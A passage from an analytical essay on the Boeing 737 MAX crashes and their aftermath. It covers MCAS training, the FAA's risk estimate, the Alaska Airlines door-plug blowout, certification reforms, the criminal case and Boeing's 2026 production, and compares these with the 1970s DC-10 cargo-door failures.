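The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of its directive and then removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the agency, told a congressional hearing in December 2019 that a name missing from the pilots' documents might have confused them in an emergency, when they needed to recognise and respond to a runaway stabiliser. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told Congress that pilots could not understand the fault without knowing how MCAS used the sensors, that the fault's symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that the directive required no training.

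The omission of MCAS's name probably matters less than the lack of training. After many airlines had asked for information, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS on 10 November, four months before the Ethiopian crash. But a written description does not let pilots practise recognising a fault while several alarms are sounding. Boeing had assumed that pilots would complete their whole response in four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen, who concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.

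At a meeting on 27 November, Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that MCAS was "a little bit of software" and that a fix might take about six weeks. One official defended MCAS's reliance on a single sensor by saying that MCAS and a trained pilot together made up the system. The pilots' representatives objected that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS existed.

Boeing's position on training hardly changed. On 30 January 2019 it proposed that pilots should only have to read about MCAS, and it told the FAA that the differences MCAS introduced did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal but doubted that reading would be enough. It had scheduled simulator tests for 13 March, but the second crash happened on 10 March. Boeing's proposal fits its commercial aim of keeping pilots out of simulators, but its staff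 may also have believed what they wrote. Admitting that pilots needed practice would have cast doubt on the assumption Boeing had relied on to certify MCAS.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated how many fatal crashes would occur if Boeing never corrected MCAS. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's standard method for estimating how many accidents a known fault will cause. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS acted on false data. They calculated that there would be 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The calculation already took account of the emergency directive.

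The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts the fleet's life at 30 years, so the FAA's prediction of 15 more fatal crashes works out to roughly one every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45 years, or one crash every three years. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer crashes. The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because a fleet as large as 4,800 aircraft will have more accidents than a smaller one at the same accident rate.

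The FAA expected Boeing to correct MCAS by July 2019, so its decision on whether to ground the aircraft depended on the risk over those seven months rather than the 15 crashes expected over the fleet's life. By a rough calculation, the seven-month risk would have looked small. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is about one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet averaging 400 aircraft for seven months accumulates about 233 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before the correction is therefore about 0.025, or a 1 in 40 chance of one crash. With a 45-year life, the chance is about 1 in 60.

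Many people would refuse to board an airliner whose fleet had a 1 in 40 chance of another crash within seven months. A regulator could still have accepted that risk without wanting to protect Boeing's sales, especially if it believed that a permanent repair was close. But the estimate depends directly on how many pilots are assumed to fail, and ten times as many failures would mean ten times as many crashes.

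| Share of pilots who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in the seven months before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.25 |

By 3 December two airline crews had faced the fault. One crashed, and the other recovered with the help of a third pilot. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2 per cent. Two flights are a very small sample, and it was bound to include a crash because a crash had prompted the FAA's analysis. Even so, those two flights gave no good reason to believe that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

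The FAA's estimate of how often sensor failures would trigger MCAS seems to have been roughly right. If pilots failed to recover 1 time in 100, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 flights on which MCAS would act on false data. Assuming Boeing's deliveries rose steadily, the fleet had accumulated about 280 aircraft-years by March 2019, enough for three such flights at the estimated rate. Three occurred, and two of them crashed. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the FAA underestimated how often pilots would fail to recover.

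If FAA staff had known that one of Boeing's own test pilots had failed to respond in time in a simulator, they would have found it harder to assume a figure of 1 in 100. They might still have used that figure. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional investigators that nothing the agency learned about MCAS after the Lion Air crash had alarmed him, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene.

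The FAA's method also made it easy to overlook a doubtful assumption. The review Congress ordered, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), found that analysts sometimes varied one input at a time but did not fully account for how several uncertainties might combine. For the MAX, varying one input would have been enough to expose the doubtful assumption. It is hard to find out whether anyone did this, because the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

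### Why the aircraft kept flying

Dickson defended the decision not to ground the MAX by saying that the FAA had believed its emergency directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. He told the hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in later written answers, he said the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and had already decided to require a change to the software's design by the time it issued the directive. The agency still had to wait for the Indonesian investigators to be fully certain of the cause.

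In February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". After the Ethiopian crash, China, Britain, France, Germany and others grounded the MAX within two days. On the evening of 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the wing flaps were up, a condition MCAS needs to activate. Bahrami recommended grounding the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon.

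The FAA had already concluded that MCAS was unsafe enough to need redesigning. After the second crash, it still wanted evidence for grounding the aircraft, when it could have shifted the burden of proof to Boeing by asking it to justify keeping the aircraft in service.

Commercial pressure is harder to find in the decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash than in Boeing's design decisions. Boeing had an interest in avoiding a grounding, and it delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash. The FAA had no sales at stake, and its officials' explanations are consistent with a sincere but mistaken faith in pilots, though they may also have been reluctant to obstruct a large manufacturer. There is little evidence either way, because the agency refused to tell the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure who had seen the risk analysis or to hand over its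 internal messages about it.

### Pilots and maintenance

Some people put more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots and working them hard, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. Because the log entry was incomplete, the crew of flight 610 lacked information that might have saved them. A Lion Air mechanic also supplied photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but Indonesia's investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked Xtra Aerospace's repair certificate because the company kept poor records and had not shown that its facilities were adequate. At Ethiopian Airlines, a whistleblower said there was a pattern of faulty repairs and alleged that staff had opened the aircraft's maintenance records the day after the crash, when they should have been sealed.

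The criticism of the pilots' experience is weaker. Both Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, and the Ethiopian captain had flown them for more than 5,500. But his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

Accident investigators disagreed too. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, published in December 2022. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance, and argued that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered. It also thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. But the board had also criticised Boeing in 2019 for its assumptions about how pilots would respond.

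If the crews and mechanics were mainly responsible, rivalry between Boeing and Airbus was a less important cause. Commercial pressure might still have mattered elsewhere, at a low-cost airline that promoted pilots quickly or a repair company that saved on equipment. There is less documentary evidence about those companies than about Boeing, so their part may be underestimated.

Better maintenance would have made false readings rarer, but a single false reading could still have made the airliner dive repeatedly. Blaming the pilots does not rule out Boeing's decisions as a cause either, because Boeing had used the pilots' expected response to justify relying on one sensor. A design that needs nearly every crew to react within seconds is a poor design if many competent crews cannot do it.

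Boeing's commercial aims also affected how well pilots could prepare. In 2017 some foreign airlines asked about simulator training for the MAX, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one out of it. That December he boasted to a colleague about how much money he was saving the company. Better training might not have prevented either crash, but Boeing had discouraged it to protect sales, so the company could not reasonably treat the pilots' mistakes as unrelated to its own conduct.

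### An aircraft that met the rules

Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS for the FAA on 17 December 2018. It acknowledged that engineers had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had relied on engineering judgement instead of analysing it in their main failure assessment. They had treated repeated activation as no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that neither these decisions nor its failure to reassess the stronger version of MCAS had broken the FAA's rules. An FAA office reached the same conclusion in a draft dated 8 February 2019, which the agency never completed.

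The inoperative alert is an exception. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress that the rules had not required Boeing to include the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. Boeing had therefore delivered aircraft that did not match the design the FAA had approved.

If Boeing and the FAA are right about the rest, commercial pressure could have had its effect without anyone breaking a rule. The rules let Boeing's engineers judge which failures to analyse and which results to report, and a more cautious judgement could mean a redesign or simulator training. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where actions that looked like violations had followed the agency's procedures. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' response times were wrong. Boeing had had evidence of this since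 2012, and no rule required it to show that evidence to the FAA.

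## Boeing's factory and the reforms after the crashes

### Ed Pierson's warning

MCAS was a fault in the design of the 737 MAX, and most of the early doubts about it came from engineers and test pilots. Ed Pierson worked in a different part of the company, as a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembles the 737. In June 2018 Boeing was raising production there from 47 aircraft a month to 52, although engines and fuselages were arriving late and mechanics had to do jobs out of sequence.

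On 9 June, less than five months before the Lion Air crash, Pierson emailed the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that workers were exhausted and were bypassing established procedures because of the schedule, some deliberately and some without realising it. He recommended temporarily shutting down the line and said that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

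The two men met about five weeks later, but Boeing did not stop the line. By his account to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Pierson, a retired naval officer, told the manager that he had seen the armed forces halt operations over smaller problems, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The email is from before both crashes, but Pierson described this exchange publicly only after them.

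Conditions at Renton probably did not cause either crash. The bad sensor on the Lion Air aircraft did not come from the factory. Renton could have contributed to the Ethiopian crash only if the cause was an electrical fault and not the bird strike that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suspected. Boeing called any link unfounded. Pierson's email is more useful as evidence of habits in the factory, because workers there were still bypassing procedures five years later.

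### How the door plug came off

Some airlines put fewer seats in the 737 MAX 9 than it can hold, so they need fewer emergency exits. Boeing fills the unused doorway with a door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that looks like ordinary wall from inside the cabin. The plug can open only after sliding upwards, clear of the fittings that stop cabin pressure from pushing it out, and four bolts keep it from sliding.

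In September 2023 an aircraft meant for Alaska Airlines needed repairs to rivets near its left door plug. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that workers at Renton opened the plug on 18 September to reach the rivets, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but nobody made one. Workers closed the plug the next day, when none of the technicians Boeing had designated for that job was on shift, and did not put the bolts back. The missing record would have prompted a quality inspection of the closed plug, so no inspection took place.

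Boeing delivered the aircraft that autumn, and the plug gradually moved upwards over many flights. On 5 January 2024, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, the plug came off at 14,830 feet. The escaping air pulled passengers' belongings out of the aircraft, and the cockpit door swung open. Of the 177 people on board, seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The accident could have been much worse at cruising altitude, with people walking about the cabin.

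The factory's layers of defence, as Rasmussen would call them, were not independent. The inspection depended on the record, so one missing record removed both, much as one bad sensor could set off MCAS.

The NTSB decided that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" failures to follow the parts-removal process. For two years before the accident, Boeing had run a voluntary safety management system, a formal programme for finding hazards before they cause harm. The NTSB found it inadequate and noted that the FAA had not formally overseen it. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said Boeing and the FAA should both have seen the deficiencies.

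NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* makes 19 recommendations, including that the FAA should keep audit records for more than five years and let its inspectors see them. Inspectors who can see only recent audits may mistake an old, recurring problem for a new one.

It is less clear whether production pressure caused the omission. Factory workers told the board's investigators that they had felt pushed to work too fast and to do jobs they had not trained for. But the board did not mention schedules or costs in its statement of probable cause, and Boeing was building fewer 737s a month in 2023 than when Pierson wrote his email. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, so inexperience may explain the omission as much as haste does.

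Normalization of deviance fits this case better than it fits MCAS. Workers had repeatedly failed to follow the removal process, the aircraft had flown safely, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had stopped the practice. But some workers may not have known they were breaking a rule, since the NTSB also told Boeing to explain more clearly when a removal record is needed.

### The 2020 certification law

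In January 2020, before the plug came off, Boeing estimated that the grounding after the two crashes would cost it more than $18 billion. The FAA let the MAX fly again that November with a revised MCAS that compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. The revision removed the fault behind the crashes but did not change how Boeing and the FAA worked together.

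In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that could change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including the ways it could fail. For new and critical features, the FAA had to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before letting the company's own employees approve the design. The law also set penalties for supervisors who interfered with employees acting for the FAA.

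Some evidence suggests that certification became stricter. In 2023 Boeing asked for an exemption that would have let its smallest model, the MAX 7, enter service before it had fixed an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door-plug failure. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, and Centre for Aviation's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) lists a redesigned anti-ice system among the changes the agency required. The FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had been more lenient with the original MAX, for example over crew alerts.

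The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, about six years later than Boeing had once planned. The test programme included nearly 1,000 flights, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). Airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s, more than 30 per cent of all outstanding MAX orders, so Boeing had strong commercial reasons to want faster approval.

Ryan calls the MAX 10 the first airliner approved under the law's full requirements, but Congress had softened one of them. The original law barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying aircraft that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them. Boeing made a reasonable safety argument that different alerts might confuse pilots who switch between versions of the 737, but the exemption also protected its sales. Families of the crash victims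 opposed the exemption.

In return, Congress required two smaller improvements across the MAX fleet. One is a "synthetic enhanced" angle-of-attack system, which checks the sensors by calculating the angle from other measurements. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

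The law took even longer to affect the factory. It required the FAA to make safety management systems compulsory for manufacturers, but the agency did not issue that rule until April 2024, three months after the door plug came off. An earlier rule might not have prevented the bolts from being left out, since Boeing already had a voluntary system that was not working well, but it would at least have given the FAA formal responsibility for checking that system.

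### The criminal case

The Department of Justice prosecuted Boeing for deceiving the FAA about MCAS, not for building an unsafe aircraft. Most of the dates below come from the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the case. Boeing admitted responsibility and promised a better compliance programme. |
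| May 2024 | The department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce that programme. |
| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. |
| May 2025 | The department agreed not to prosecute, in a deal worth $1.1 billion. |
| November 2025 | O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge. |

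The 2021 settlement was meant to stop employees from deceiving regulators, so a factory worker's failure to record a removed part did not obviously breach it. But the door plug came off two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, and the Justice Department declared a breach four months later. The timing suggests that the accident led prosecutors to check more closely whether Boeing had kept its promises, although the breach they described concerned compliance with fraud laws.

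In October 2022 Judge O'Connor had ruled that the conspiracy "directly and proximately" harmed the people who died. His finding supports the view that withholding information about MCAS contributed to the crashes. But he made it to decide whether the families had rights as crime victims, and no jury ever considered the charge against Boeing.

Fortune (2025) reported that the department defended the dismissal by saying a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. That was a real risk, since a jury had already acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot. In *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, Wicho (2025) reports that Judge O'Connor noted that prosecutors had once thought Boeing needed an independent monitor and now trusted it to hire its own consultant. He agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not secure the accountability that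 passengers' safety required, but he did not think he had the power to reject it.

The families appealed and lost. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that Boeing's own breach had ended the 2021 agreement and made any challenge to it moot. It also held that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest, so it never ruled on whether the settlement did enough for safety. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

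Civil cases continue. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports an August 2026 award to the family of an engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight. The jury was the third in federal court in Illinois to consider damages for that crash. Boeing accepted liability in 2021, so these trials are about how much it should pay and add little evidence about what caused the accident.

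Critics who call the penalties too small are probably right about the sums, since $1.1 billion is less than 3 per cent of what Boeing spent on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. But a bigger fine might not have helped much. Boeing had lost more than $18 billion and still did not have reliable paperwork at Renton in September 2023, and the workers who closed the door plug were probably not thinking about penalties. An independent monitor might have done more, because it could have checked whether procedures worked in practice and reported to someone outside the company.

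### The expert panel and the production limit

The 2020 law also required the FAA to appoint a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of Boeing employees to act on the FAA's behalf. The panel's 24 members began work in 2023, before the door-plug failure. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. Their report, published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many workers did not understand the company's new safety procedures or know which of several channels to use when reporting a concern.

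The panel acknowledged that Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and lay-offs. Boeing's own survey had found a similar fear of retaliation in 2016, so seven years of reform had reduced the problem but not removed it. The panel's evidence is fairly strong because its members were not investigating an accident and did most of their interviews before the next one happened.

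In January 2024 the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The other remedies mainly served to detect danger or punish deceit, but the cap reduced production pressure itself, because managers had less reason to rush work if they could not sell the extra output. The FAA also tied any increase in the cap to measures of factory quality, such as hours of rework and the amount of unfinished work that moved down the line.

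For more than a year, though, the limit was higher than what Boeing could build. The company slowed the line to deal with defects, and then a strike in the autumn of 2024 stopped it for nearly two months. Boeing did not reach 38 a month until the middle of 2025, and in October the FAA raised the limit to 42. The cap may have kept managers from trying to catch up too quickly, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the strike and Boeing's own slowdown.

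### Boeing in 2026

The best official evidence of improvement came in July 2026, when the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that each aircraft is safe to fly. Boeing had lost this authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks, and their inspections produced comparable findings over eight months. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) presents the decision as a sign of better factory quality.

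Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories over the same period. If Boeing's inspectors had been overlooking defects, the FAA's inspectors should have found more during their weeks. The comparison is less useful for judging how many defects there were, and the announcement gives no counts. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in a few years.

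The final certificate is also a weak safeguard against a fault like the missing bolts. Boeing was not authorized to issue certificates for the MAX in 2023, so the Alaska Airlines aircraft must have received its certificate from the FAA. By then the cabin wall covered the plug. Returning this task to Boeing may therefore do little harm to safety if FAA inspectors use the time saved to look for problems earlier in production, as the agency intends.

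Kelly Ortberg, who became Boeing's chief executive in August 2024, has promised to change its culture. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'* reported that he saw the turnaround gaining momentum. He has an interest in saying so, and his handling of the production rate is better evidence because it has cost the company something.

In October 2026 Ortberg said that Boeing would not reach its target of 47 737s a month until early 2027 and would miss its goal of delivering 500 in 2026. The share price fell sharply, according to KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production and free cash flow* (2026). EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026) reported that Boeing had delivered 367 in the first nine months, or about 41 a month. Meeting the goal would have required about 44 a month for the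 rest of the year, an increase that a management determined to meet it might have attempted.

However, Ortberg may have had no choice. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay to slow wing production. The fall in the share price also shows that investors still penalise Boeing for going slowly. Reaching 47 aircraft a month will only return Boeing to the rate it was speeding up from when Pierson asked it to stop the line.

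## The DC-10 cargo door, 1969 to 1974

On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris and crashed, killing 346 people, the same number as the two 737 MAX crashes combined. McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing took over in 1997, made the plane. An earlier flight had revealed the fault in the door, but DC-10s kept flying, as the MAX did after its first crash.

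McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar were both wide-bodied aircraft with an engine on each wing and a third in the tail, and the two companies were selling them to the same airlines. In *DC-10 Case*, John Fielder writes that the market could support only two makers of such large aircraft. Boeing's 747 was already well established, so either McDonnell Douglas or Lockheed would have to withdraw at a heavy loss. That was a worse prospect than Boeing faced in 2011, when it risked losing orders to Airbus but not its place in the market. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, McDonnell Douglas rushed the DC-10 into production to catch up with the TriStar.

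### A door that opened outwards

Cabin pressure holds many aircraft doors shut. A cargo door that opens outwards leaves more room for freight, but the pressure pushes it outwards and only the latches hold it. On the DC-10, an electric actuator turned four hooks around rollers on the door sill. The pressure could not force the hooks back once they had turned fully, but if they stopped short, it acted through the linkage on two bolts that held the actuator in place. A difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch between the hold and the outside air, which the aircraft reached in an ordinary climb, was enough to break those bolts.

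The designers had tried to make a half-latched door obvious. After the latches closed, a ground worker pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind them and shut a small vent. If the latches were out of place, they were supposed to block the pins. The handle would then stay up, the vent would stay open so that the aircraft could not pressurise, and a warning light would stay on in the cockpit. But the handle, vent and light all depended on the same linkage, which could bend. Tests in 1972 showed that a force of about 120 pounds on the handle could shut the vent without engaging the pins, and that the bending could also turn off the light.

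Losing the door was dangerous mainly because the cabin floor above it could collapse. Air normally pressed equally on both sides of the floor, so the designers had made it strong enough for people and seats but not for a large difference in pressure. When the door came off, the air in the hold escaped immediately, while the air in the cabin still pressed down. At 11,000 feet, with the cabin near sea-level pressure, the difference was about 5 pounds per square inch, or 720 pounds per square foot. The vents between the cabin and the hold were too small to relieve it. The control cables from the cockpit to the tail ran through the floor beams, so a collapse could cut or jam all of them at once, including the backups.

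### Three years of warnings

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, designed and built the fuselage and its doors for McDonnell Douglas. In 1969 its engineers prepared a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences. Clyde & Co's *Case Studies in Engineering and Ethical Failures* describes nine life-threatening failure sequences in the analysis, including the ones that later occurred over Windsor and near Paris. McDonnell Douglas had told Convair not to rely much on cockpit warning lights, and even less on the alertness of ground crews. Nobody showed Convair's analysis to the FAA, and the analyses that McDonnell Douglas submitted did not mention cargo door malfunctions.

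In July 1970 a cargo door blew off during a ground pressure test, and the floor collapsed. The FAA, whose inspectors knew about the test, told McDonnell Douglas to correct the problem. Over the next two years airlines sent the company more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the door, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a 1976 television programme.

On 30 May 1972 McDonnell Douglas advised airlines to fit thicker wiring because some latch actuators were not getting enough power. It gave flight delays as the reason for the change, since workers were having to latch doors by hand. Normalization of deviance fits the case best here, because people had come to treat trouble with a safety-critical latch as a scheduling nuisance.

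Thirteen days later, on 12 June, an American Airlines worker in Detroit could not close the handle of a DC-10's rear cargo door normally, so he forced it with his knee. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) reports that the door came off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the floor fell into the hold. The pilots lost the use of the rudder and the tail engine, but some of the elevator cables held, and they landed back in Detroit using the two wing engines. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

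The crew flew well, but they were also lucky that few people were sitting over the hold. According to BEA, the French air accident bureau, the outcome was not catastrophic because the floor was lightly loaded.

### The Applegate memo

On 27 June Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote to J. B. Hurt, who managed the company's DC-10 support programme. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), he called McDonnell Douglas's proposed door repairs "Bandaid fixes" and recalled how the floor had failed in the 1970 test. He also argued that a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a mid-air collision could open the hold just as suddenly. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him as predicting that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years and adding, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane."

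Applegate wanted Convair to raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas, but his managers decided against it. Fielder traces the decision to a "reliance clause" in the contract. If Convair disagreed with the design, it had to object during the design stage or pay for any changes that followed. By 1972 DC-10s were already leaving the factory, so Convair might have had to pay to rebuild them. According to Design News, the managers thought McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problem. Both reasons may well have influenced them.

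Such a clause ordinarily serves to stop a subcontractor from demanding expensive changes late in a project. But it also penalised Convair for acting on anything it learned after the design stage, including what it learned from the Windsor incident. The biographical article *Dan Applegate* quotes Applegate as worrying about "long term Convair liability", so he was partly arguing that silence would cost the company more.

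Convair's managers look more like amoral calculators than the engineers who reviewed MCAS in 2016 do. They had a written prediction that aircraft would crash, and they seem to have weighed it against what a fix might cost Convair. But if they sincerely thought that McDonnell Douglas knew everything Applegate knew, they may not have seen their silence as accepting the danger.

### A gentleman's agreement

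After Windsor, FAA staff drafted an airworthiness directive, a public order that requires airlines to change an aircraft by a deadline or stop flying it. Foreign governments also receive these directives. McDonnell Douglas asked to handle the matter through service bulletins, in which a manufacturer advises the owners of its aircraft. John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, agreed to this in a phone call with Jackson McGowen, who ran the company's airliner division, and the FAA never issued the directive.

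In a 1975 television documentary, part of which The MacNeil/Lehrer Report showed the following year, Shaffer said "we knew how to fix it" and that he had expected the work to be finished on every aircraft by that Friday evening. One of the main repairs was an inch-wide peephole through which a ground worker could check a locking pin. Design News points out that the door was about 15 feet above the ground and that the worker would need a torch at night. The repair depended on the alertness of ground crews, which McDonnell Douglas had told Convair not to rely on.

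A second bulletin recommended a support plate to stop workers from forcing the handle down. This was the more important change, but McDonnell Douglas sent the bulletin without the "alert" label it had put on the peephole bulletin.

On 6 July, within a month of the incident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a door that nobody could close unless the pins were engaged, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. Shaffer replied the next day that airlines were already inspecting the doors and would make two modifications, neither of them the support plate. He added that complete venting of the floor might not be feasible, but promised to consider it. The FAA did not require a repair to either the door or the floor.

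### The crash near Paris

The DC-10 that crashed was still at the factory when McDonnell Douglas issued the bulletins. The company's records listed the support plate as fitted. According to the FAA's later account, the French investigators found that the plate was missing, although somebody had started the job by roughly bevelling part of the lock tube. The half-finished work suggests carelessness more than a plan to deceive. But Bruce Page, one of three *Sunday Times* reporters who wrote a book about the crash, said in 1976 that the three had not been able to get the whole truth about those records.

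By March 1974 the pins were also so badly adjusted that they no longer reached far enough to block the handle. The worker who closed the door in Paris noticed nothing unusual, and nobody looked through the peephole. Design News reports that the worker could not read the instructions beside the peephole and had never been taught what it was for. A strike at British Airways had filled the flight with passengers, so the floor was carrying far more weight than it had over Windsor. At about 11,000 feet the door came off. Six passengers fell out with their seats, the collapsing floor cut the control cables, and the aircraft hit the ground 77 seconds later.

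Britain published a translation of the French commission's report as *8/1976 Turkish Airlines DC-10, TC-JAV, 3 March 1974* (1976). The commission gave several causes, including the missing plate, the bad adjustments and the failure to use the peephole. It also concluded that the Windsor accident had made all these risks evident almost 21 months earlier and that nobody had taken effective action. It recommended binding directives whenever safety could be seriously at risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

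A U.S. House subcommittee opened hearings that same month, recorded in the House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Review of procedures and policies of FAA and NTSB* (1974). The documentary in which Shaffer appeared quoted Congress as accusing the FAA of "a sluggishness that approaches an indifference to public safety" and of leaving too much to McDonnell Douglas.

The FAA made the door repairs compulsory only four days after the crash. Design News says the same order in 1972 would probably have saved the aircraft. The FAA doubts it, because the records already wrongly showed the work as complete, and an order might have produced the same false entry. A legal deadline would at least have given inspectors a reason to check. Better floor vents would have been a more reliable protection, because they would have worked however the door came off. In 1975 the FAA ordered stronger or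 better-vented floors on all wide-bodied airliners, which showed that the remedy Shaffer had doubted within a day was possible.

### How much the rivalry explains

The documents from before the crash are mostly about things other than competition with Lockheed. Applegate wrote about safety and liability, Convair's managers were thinking about their contract, and the wiring bulletin was about flight delays. The claim that the race with Lockheed led McDonnell Douglas to neglect the door comes from later writers, and Fielder says only that the door "might" have had more attention without that race. A company in a hurry has a reason not to reopen a design, but so does one that is saving money or trusts its safeguards. For the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing's own documents connect commercial aims with particular design decisions.

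The rivalry probably did more to shape the response to Windsor. A public order would have drawn attention to the DC-10's fault while airlines were still choosing between it and the TriStar, and Fielder thinks the agreement avoided this. That is a convincing reason for McDonnell Douglas to propose service bulletins, but it doesn't explain why the FAA accepted them when it could have refused.

Weak regulation explains that better. The law at the time required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Daugherty, an FAA official, told Time that the agency was not too friendly with manufacturers, but he conceded that congressmen who wanted jobs for their districts pressed it to approve new aircraft quickly. Shaffer may also have believed that a telephone call was the fastest way to get the doors repaired.

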